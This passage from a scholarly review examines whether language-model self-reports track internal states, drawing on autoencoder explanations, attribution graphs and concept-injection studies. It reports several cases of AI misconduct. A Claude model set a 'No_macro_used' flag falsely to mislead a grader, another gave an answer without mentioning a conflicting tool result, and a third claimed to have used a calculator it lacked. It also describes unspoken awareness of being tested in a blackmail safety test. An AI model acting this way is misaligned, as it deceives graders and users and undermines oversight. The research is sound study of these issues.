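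### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't show whether an explanation is true, however good the reconstruction is. They imagine an explanation in two parts, first that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and second that in this state the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the state and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part describes what the state does. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it won't change the score. If it does affect the reconstruction, its score depends on where it moves the vector, so a false statement that moved the vector to the same place would score equally well.

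Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The trend was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld think we should expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what a state does.

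Šekrst and Geld offer only an argument, but Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar idea on one released autoencoder. He gave its reconstructor several explanations and ranked them by how close each reconstruction came to the original activation. In 40 conversations, he compared the correct explanation with eight from other conversations, and the correct one ranked higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in the explanation, for example from trademark to copyright. The original ranked above these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

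The second test used only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also assumed that the original explanations were true. That is doubtful given how many false claims others have found, and a reconstructor can't be expected to favor the truth when both versions are false. But the contrast with 320 out of 320 is hard to dismiss, and it concerns the easiest claims to check, those about the conversation.

Šekrst and Geld show that a good score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, but not that explanations of what a state does are usually false. They suggest using the rhyme experiment as a routine test. A researcher edits the doubtful part of an explanation and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, she steers the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the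 explanation predicts.

### Whose report it is

The best reason to call an explanation a self-report is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, with whatever ability the target has to put its own states into words. Anthropic describes the core idea as training Claude "to explain its own activations". The state also causes the explanation, since the verbalizer receives only the activation and a fixed prompt. An ordinary self-report may have a much weaker connection with the state it describes, because a model can produce one by repeating what people write about language models.

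The trained verbalizer, however, is a different network from the target. It learned to describe activations by training on another model's summaries, and reinforcement learning then changed its weights to make its descriptions more useful to the reconstructor. The activation comes from a separate run of the target, which never receives the explanation. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asks of research on models' reports whether the reporting model is the one in the state, and whether the report concerns its current state or that of an offline copy. He treats tools like activation oracles as separate from the model they describe because the model has no access to their outputs, and the same reasoning applies to a verbalizer.

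Šekrst and Geld call a verbalizer's account of a state's purpose "a first-person presentation of a third-person interpretation". The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom they cite, thinks that people also know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves. If he is right, a person's statement about her beliefs is an interpretation but still a self-report, because the interpreter is part of her. The verbalizer is not part of the target model, so its account is not the target's self-report. Similarly, if a woman learned to read brain scans and described her identical twin's scan, having a similar brain might help her, but her description would not be her twin's report.

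An explanation is better classed as an instrument reading than as a self-report, because the copy that produces it may not have to match the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their autoencoders seem to work on other versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully. The method without any training comes closest to self-report, because the same weights produce both the activation and the description. Even then, the model is describing an activation from an earlier run that a researcher has put into its prompt. A trained translator could also lead to a self-report if researchers showed the target the explanation and the target then wrote "I was planning to rhyme with rabbit", but that report would be based on the explanation.

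### What translation adds to the evidence claim

A translation isn't a report by the target, so using one is compatible with the evidence claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be honest where the target would not be, because its training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. Šekrst and Geld answer that a complete enough description will identify the state but may not explain what it does. A verbalizer copied from the target could also share the target's limitations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some states, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the model itself can't describe, may have no verbal equivalent.

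The best evidence that translations reveal something the model doesn't report comes from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or explanations of a few of its own activations on that text. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better with the explanations. The same model read both, so the gain didn't come from using a more capable model to read the explanations.

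The verbalizer could still have inferred something about the text's author that the target model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than the activation encodes. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so training one on the same activations would help show whether they encode the author's native language.

Bazzani and Mossing had less success recovering the reasons for a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. A judge then had to decide, from the autoencoder's explanation of an activation, whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training,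 and design changes that improved most other scores didn't help. This may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Šekrst and Geld expect explanations to be least reliable on questions like this one, about what caused an answer.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims with a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify. This makes explanations more accurate about the text, but if BERT represents a noun as a verb, the same reward favours an explanation containing "noun". Lek and colleagues expect training on the source text to bias explanations away from what the activation alone provides.

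Explanations are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language. This evidence didn't depend on Claude's own account of the switch or on the verbalizer being accurate.

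## Cases in which internal content and the model's report differ

Opus 4.6's activations seem to have represented Russian for some time before it replied in Russian, although its text didn't mention the language. But nobody had asked the model what language it thought the user spoke, so its silence is little evidence of what it took its states to represent. For the separability claim, silence shows that a model doesn't report a content, but showing that the model doesn't take its state to have that content requires more evidence.

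### Four kinds of difference

Suppose Anna is jealous of a colleague who got the promotion she wanted. She might say nothing about it, or sincerely deny it when a friend asks. She might say she is angry about an unfair decision and believe that this is all she feels, or say she is delighted while knowing that she isn't. She fails to report her jealousy in all four cases, but only the sincere denial and the sincere misdescription are evidence that she doesn't take herself to be jealous. If she keeps quiet, she may know that she is jealous, and if she lies, she presumably does.

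Sincerity is harder to define for a language model. A minimal standard is that a report is sincere if nothing in the network marks it as false. A model that just repeats what people usually write meets this standard, though it may have no attitude towards its own states. So a false report can show that the model failed to describe a state correctly without showing that it had a mistaken belief about that state.

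An apparent difference between a state's content and the model's report can have other explanations. The method used to interpret the state may have assigned it the wrong content. The state may be about the text rather than the model's own situation, just as a reader's thought that a character is jealous isn't about the reader. Or the model may have a second state that accurately represents the first but never affects its output, in which case the model did in some sense represent itself as being in the first state.

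Concept-injection experiments, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices, may provide an example. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites a finding by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that the residual stream can show that a model has detected the concept even when its answer denies this. Detecting an added concept may require a second-order state, meaning a state about what is in the model's own activations. If so, the model had such a state and its answer contradicted it.

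### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer and of how strongly each one affected the others. They found two main paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and from there to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
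2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and from there to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together, these paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers also drew a graph for the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before.

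The researchers attribute this difference to how the model learned to add and how it learned to explain addition. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever internal steps training produced, and nothing made its explanations match those steps.

Attribution graphs show only part of a computation, so this one could have missed a step in which the model carries the 1. But the researchers have good evidence that the addition-table feature does what its label suggests. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

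A better objection is that the model may not have been describing its own states. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants a method that anyone can check, and the school method meets that request. The model wrote "I added", but people also write this when they set out a standard method. On this reading, the reply leaves out the states that produced the answer but doesn't misdescribe them.

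This objection applies less well to another of the researchers' examples. They asked the model for an answer that depended on the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the attribution graph suggested that it had guessed. The researchers compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A speaker who does this isn't lying, but she isn't sincere in the ordinary sense either, so her statement is poor evidence of what she believes about her own states.

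The model might also have an internal state that accurately represents how it adds, but that its answer fails to express. There is no sign of one in the graph, and it is hard to see why training would have produced one. The addition case is therefore good evidence that parts of a model can have contents, such as "the sum is near 92", that the model leaves out when explaining how it reached an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model has a false belief about how it adds.

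### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But a natural language autoencoder's explanation of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

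Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each transcript, they took the following steps:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, leaving out calls to tools.
2. They used the autoencoder to translate the activation at each token into an explanation.
3. A grader, itself a language model, judged whether each explanation referred to a test. One such explanation was enough for the whole transcript to count as "aware".
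4. A separate grader judged whether Claude had mentioned being tested in its own text.

Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic reports that the explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. The figure was 16% on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and Claude never mentioned a test in those runs. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%. Across the sixteen evaluations Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, measured awareness was above 5% on ten, and on seven of those ten Claude's text never mentioned being tested.

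These percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed that it was in a test. If the 50 explanations were independent of one another, a rate of only 0.6% per explanation would be enough to mark 26% of transcripts as aware, since

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than Claude's own text did. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the passage where Claude mentions a test, and even the explanations for tokens right next to such a passage didn't mention a test.

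Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that they have no ground truth to compare the measure with, because nobody can observe what the model really believes, so they changed things that ought to affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, and they also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry problem, for example, originally asked the reader to identify a compound from four lettered options. In the new version, someone says they have just made the compound in the lab and wants help working out which one it is. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

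They also steered the model with a vector computed by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

#### Whether the state is about a test or about the text

The autoencoder's verbalizer could be wrong. It mentions tests less often for real conversations than for benchmarks, so it isn't making up these references at a constant rate. But its false claims are usually related to the subject of the text, so it might be more likely to invent a test when the text looks like one. The steering results help address this possibility because they show that the explanations change when the activations are changed along a direction connected with testing.

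The possibility that the state is about the text is harder to rule out. One explanation counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions). Someone can recognise an exam question in a textbook without thinking that she is sitting an exam. In the comparison with real use, the grader marked two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The realistic prompts don't settle the question either, since rewriting an exam question as a request for help removes both the exam format and a reason to suspect a test.

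A state about the model's own situation should affect how the model behaves. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that during safety tests, Claude's activations sometimes represented words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations could lead Claude to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not, which suggests that Claude was using them to decide what to do. This doesn't establish whether the content was "I am being tested" or "this story is made up", because either might change how Claude behaves.

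Whichever content is right, Claude's silence doesn't show that it was unaware of its own suspicion. Researchers could ask Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because the question could lead Claude to notice clues it had missed, and because Claude might not answer honestly. Those are good reasons not to use the answer as a measure of what Claude believed earlier, but knowing whether Claude admits or denies the suspicion when asked would be useful for assessing the separability claim.

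### Statements that a model may mark as false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a case in which a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to find the answer by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. Its instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also that the model should report results accurately.

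The explanations suggest that Claude worked out 491 before using the tool and then drew on that result. An attribution graph supports this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was reading the problem, and its answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The explanations also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Claude registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. That seems reasonable, although it depends on a few explanations from a method that often produces false claims. It is also unclear what Claude would have marked as false, since 491 is the correct answer to the arithmetic problem and is misleading only as a report of what the tool returned.

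During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script, though anyone reading the script could see that this was false. Explanations of its internal states described the variable as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, but none of this reasoning appeared in Claude's text.

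The verbalizer may have invented this motive after picking up the contradiction between the variable and the macro. But if the explanations are right, the false statement is about the code, not about Claude's own states, and a model can mark a statement about code as false without having any view about its own beliefs. The plan is still content that Claude doesn't report. However, the case isn't evidence that Claude failed to notice the plan, since a model that had noticed it would have the same reason to hide it.

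### Ratings of the model's own mood

Researchers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state with a number, for example in assessments of its welfare. Martorell and Bianchi tested what these ratings measure in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked at how happy, interested, focused and impulsive each model was. For each scale, they had the model answer questions while playing one extreme, such as happy, and then the other, such as sad. They made a probe from the difference between the average activations in the two roles.

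Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns with another model that played the user. After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked for a rating, such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". They removed the question before the conversation continued so that it couldn't affect later turns. They recorded the probe's score twice, over the model's last response before the question and at the start of its answer.

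Over the ten turns, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. The probe scores from before the question also explained little of the variation in ratings, only 2.0% on average even in the combinations of model and scale where the two were positively and significantly related. The scores from after the question explained 13.6% in the combinations where they were related to the ratings.

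One reason is that asking the question changed the state. Compared with the user's real next message, the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last response moved the score just as much. But the ratings still had some connection to the states that the probes detect. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the average rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the scale.

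A rating isn't clearly false if it fits the model's state after the question but not its state before. If you wake someone by asking whether she is asleep, her "no" is true, but you can't use it to learn whether she was asleep a moment earlier. Martorell and Bianchi's result is therefore a reason for caution when using ratings to infer an earlier state, but it is not good evidence that the models misdescribe the state they are in when they answer.

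The ratings were also not very specific, which is stronger evidence of misdescription. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and scale. The models' ratings of themselves were related almost as closely to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant", which also refers to the model. Larger models were no better at rating the specific state, though all eight were much smaller than the leading commercial models.

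The probes might be inaccurate, but they passed two tests. In one, Martorell and Bianchi steered a model in opposite directions along a probe, and another model picked which response was, for example, happier. It picked correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure the mood a response expresses rather than an internal state behind it. The probe's score after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

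A probe for an emotion may track someone else's emotion rather than the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose research on emotion concepts Martorell and Bianchi cite, found that such probes track the emotions of any character in a text. They also found that steering with these representations changes the model's behavior, so the model seems to use them. A "sad" feature might be active while a model talks to someone whose dog has died, and the model might then rate its own happiness 8 out of 10. The rating doesn't contradict the feature if the feature represents the user's sadness.

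### Which contents are available for report

Some contents may go unreported because they aren't in a form that the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method, the *Jacobian lens*, for finding the ones that are. Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry this change forward, so it slightly alters the final stream at position t and at later positions t′. The lens uses the average size and direction of this effect over many positions and 1,000 texts:

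J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would make the model more likely to produce at some point, on average over many contexts. Because of this averaging, they can include words that the model is not about to produce.

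Each token has its own direction in the activations at a given layer. Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* for whatever can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it includes many things that the model doesn't say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

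Gurnee and colleagues tested whether reports depend on J-space in particular. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's full representation of each item into a J-space part, which made up only 6–7% of it, and the rest. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, this happened in only 5% of trials, and in none when they also kept the new item from re-entering J-space.

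J-space is expected to affect reports, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The finding that some tasks use the same information without relying on J-space is more informative. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length and gave it three tasks. In each task, they replaced any number in the forties in J-space with the matching number in the sixties.

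| Task | Numbers in the lens reading | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Say how many characters are in a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model needs the line length for all three tasks. When it continues the passage, it uses this information outside J-space. When it has to state the length, a version of it appears in J-space and determines the answer. So the state that produces the report may differ from the one that guides the line breaks. This resembles Stich's suggestion that asking Hess's subjects about the enlarged pupils would have led them to form a new belief.

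In another experiment, the model read passages in Spanish and other languages, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped the name of the language in J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They tested the questions and the continuation in separate runs, so the model never gave a wrong answer and wrote Spanish in the same response. The swap produced a false report about the passage but left intact whatever the model uses to write in the right language. This is a better test than the addition case because the researchers caused the difference themselves.

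J-space may also help explain the addition case. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers. Perhaps J-space contains the result of each step but not the operations that produce it, such as looking up a last digit. A model could then give the right sum but have only what people write about addition to draw on when describing its method. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and methods.

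The lens can detect only content that matches a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network's layers. The model may still be able to report, in a longer phrase, content that the lens misses.

Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the "global workspace", which, according to one theory, the brain uses to make some information available to many processes at once. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can describe this information, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for their work on the theory, find several close similarities between J-space and the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

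A state in J-space is available for report, but it isn't necessarily second-order. When "spider" is in J-space, the content is about an animal, and the model needn't represent that it is thinking about one. But some readings look second-order. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange", as well as "thinking", "thoughts" and "imagery", and none of these words appeared in the model's text. The last three may describe what the model was doing, in which case it had a second-order state that it didn't report. They may also just describe the instruction to concentrate.

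## Cases in which a report tracks an internal state

A language model can describe itself correctly without drawing on its internal states, because its training text contains many true statements about language models. To show that a report tracks an internal state, researchers have to find out both whether the report is true and what produced it.

### What makes a report introspective

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective.

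1. *Accuracy*: the description is true. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails this criterion if Claude meant it to describe how it had added 36 and 59.
2. *Grounding*: the state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so is right, but it hasn't examined its own design.
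3. *Internality*: the state's influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model fails this if it realises that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules only by reading the strange replies it has already given.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate units that make a model likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love" because that is now the likeliest word.

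Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only the first two of Lindsey's criteria. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers. They also asked Gemini about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. At a low setting, Gemini correctly inferred from its predictable replies that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature helped cause the report. The report fails Lindsey's third criterion, since anyone who read the replies could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey's stricter definition is more useful here, because a report based on the transcript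 doesn't show that the model has access to anything its readers lack.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. A test needs a question that the model wouldn't answer correctly just because the state made a related word more likely. For example, a push towards "love" doesn't by itself make a model say "yes" when someone asks whether it notices an unexpected thought.

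### Concept injection

Lindsey puts a state into the model and asks about it. For the concept of bread, the procedure is:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation just before it replies. Do the same for other words, and subtract their average:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words)

2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
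3. While the model processes the question and answers, steer it by adding the vector to the residual stream at one layer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another language model grade the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, claims detection, names the concept, and claims detection *before* mentioning the concept.

The requirement about order is meant to enforce internality. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then said that something was odd.

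Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would produce this result only about 5% of the time, so the real rate is probably below 3%. Many failures were plain denials, but some showed the concept's influence. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

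When Lindsey injected the vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", it didn't say "yes" more often. This suggests that the vectors don't simply make "yes" more likely in Opus 4.1, though other models may differ. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Godet found injections made Mistral-22B more likely to say "yes" in general, even to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

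The model might also claim detection only because doing so lets it talk about bread. To remove that reason, Lindsey told the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%. Random vectors were much less effective, leading to claims of detection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much larger size.

### How models detect an injection

Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model, detects injections. It detected about 39% of them with no false alarms. They divided the output of its feed-forward blocks into features, using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder. Some features, which they call *gates*, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. In the layers just after an injection, very many other features respond to the added vector and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

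Resetting the most important gates to their values from a run without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the model's reply was started with a claim of detection and the model had only to fill in the concept, it still named the right one 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the gates were changed. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept therefore seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms.

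They also found evidence that the injected vectors don't simply push the model towards answering "yes". If a vector worked that way, the opposite vector would push towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected both injections.

It is less clear that this mechanism includes a second-order state. Many gates are active before or during negative answers to all sorts of questions, so their content might be closer to "answer no" than to "my processing is normal". Some features that suppress the gates are about the injected concept itself, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. These findings explain how an internal change leads to a report, but a chain of first-order states might be enough to produce that report.

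Training strongly affected the reports. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model's "No" may therefore reflect how it learned to answer such questions.

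In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model usually denied the injection, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts they had injected carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect guesses would have carried about 3.17 bits if the concepts were equally common.

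#### Whether to report, and what to report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to report where a vector had been injected instead of which concept it represented. They injected the vector at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, or nowhere, and the model had to answer with the word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. Three small models chose the right position in 44–66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures come from concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The models were also quite sensitive to the choice of labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly reported a position in about 87% of trials without an injection.

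The researchers found two groups of attention heads, the units within an attention block that move information between positions. *Gate heads* in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the injection position from the router heads' run. When they set the gate heads' outputs to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads had the right position.

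Macar and colleagues found little role for attention in Gemma. The difference may come from the tasks, since only attention can carry information about an injection at an earlier word to the position where the model answers.

### Reports of learned preferences

Training never prepares a model for an injected vector. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that a model had learned from examples. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as one buying a washing machine. Each character gave weights to five attributes, including noise and price, but the training data included only the choices, not these weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute and compared its answer with weights they had worked out from its choices.

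After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers suspected that the later model used the same stored information to choose and to report. To test this, they added a small set of trainable weights to each version, taught both a new character's preferences, and measured how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 is an exact match, averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate reports.

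This is good evidence that the accurate group's reports are grounded, but the scores overlap too much to classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but comes from a different source than its choices do. A preference of this kind is also a lasting disposition, so an accurate report of it doesn't show that the model monitors what it is computing at the time.

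### Introspection or a sense that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current evidence doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a state that represents another state. In concept injection, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something is unusual. They therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't alter its activations.

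Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's result but often described manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. The researchers couldn't run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used.

Zou and colleagues hold that noticing an unusual internal state is enough for introspection, as long as the report is grounded and internal and isn't a direct translation of the state into words. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect an anomaly even when they can't reliably say what it is about. They argue that this mechanism is consistent with leading theories of human introspection.

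The prompt about an obsession presumably also changes the model's activations. If the model then reports an injected thought, the report may be right that a concept is unusually active and wrong only about how it got there. Similarly, someone can know that a tune is in her head without knowing whether she has just heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could fail to detect where a state came from. Their experiment therefore shows only that the models weren't specifically tracking interventions on their activations, not that they have no introspection.

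Theories that base content on history support a similar conclusion. Lindsey points out that these models never encountered injections during training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. Its function might be to indicate that something doesn't fit the context. In that case, its response to the strange prompt is correct, and the model's mistake is to call the anomaly an injected thought.

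But detecting an anomaly may not require a second-order state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Such a rule could be accurate, grounded and internal without representing an activation *as* an activation. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as concept vectors left accuracy below chance, so models don't seem to use a rule quite this simple. A more complicated detector could still be first-order. Its state would more plausibly count as second-order if it responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model used it for other purposes, such as deciding when to be less confident.

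### Privileged access

A system has *privileged access* to its states if it can learn about them in a way that an outsider with the same input can't. Some apparent successes at self-report don't require this. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a language model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues matched the model's accuracy with simple classifiers given only the vectors for the input words. The model could therefore have succeeded by using what the sentences in each group had in common, without privileged access to its activations.

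A stronger test compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. As Lindsey recounts, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues then found that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that self-prediction had no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain.

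Even if a model has a real advantage in predicting its own answers, that advantage might not involve a second-order state. The model can compute its answer and read off the relevant property. Singh and colleagues similarly attribute the advantage of models trained to describe their own activations to architecture, because such a model already processes information in the same format as the activations it describes.

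A person's access to her own pain presumably depends on how her nerves are connected, so explaining a model's access to its internal states by its architecture doesn't show that the access is unreal. The better objection is that access isn't enough for introspection. A language model uses its internal states in every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody thinks that this judgement alone is introspective.

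### Access and inference in people

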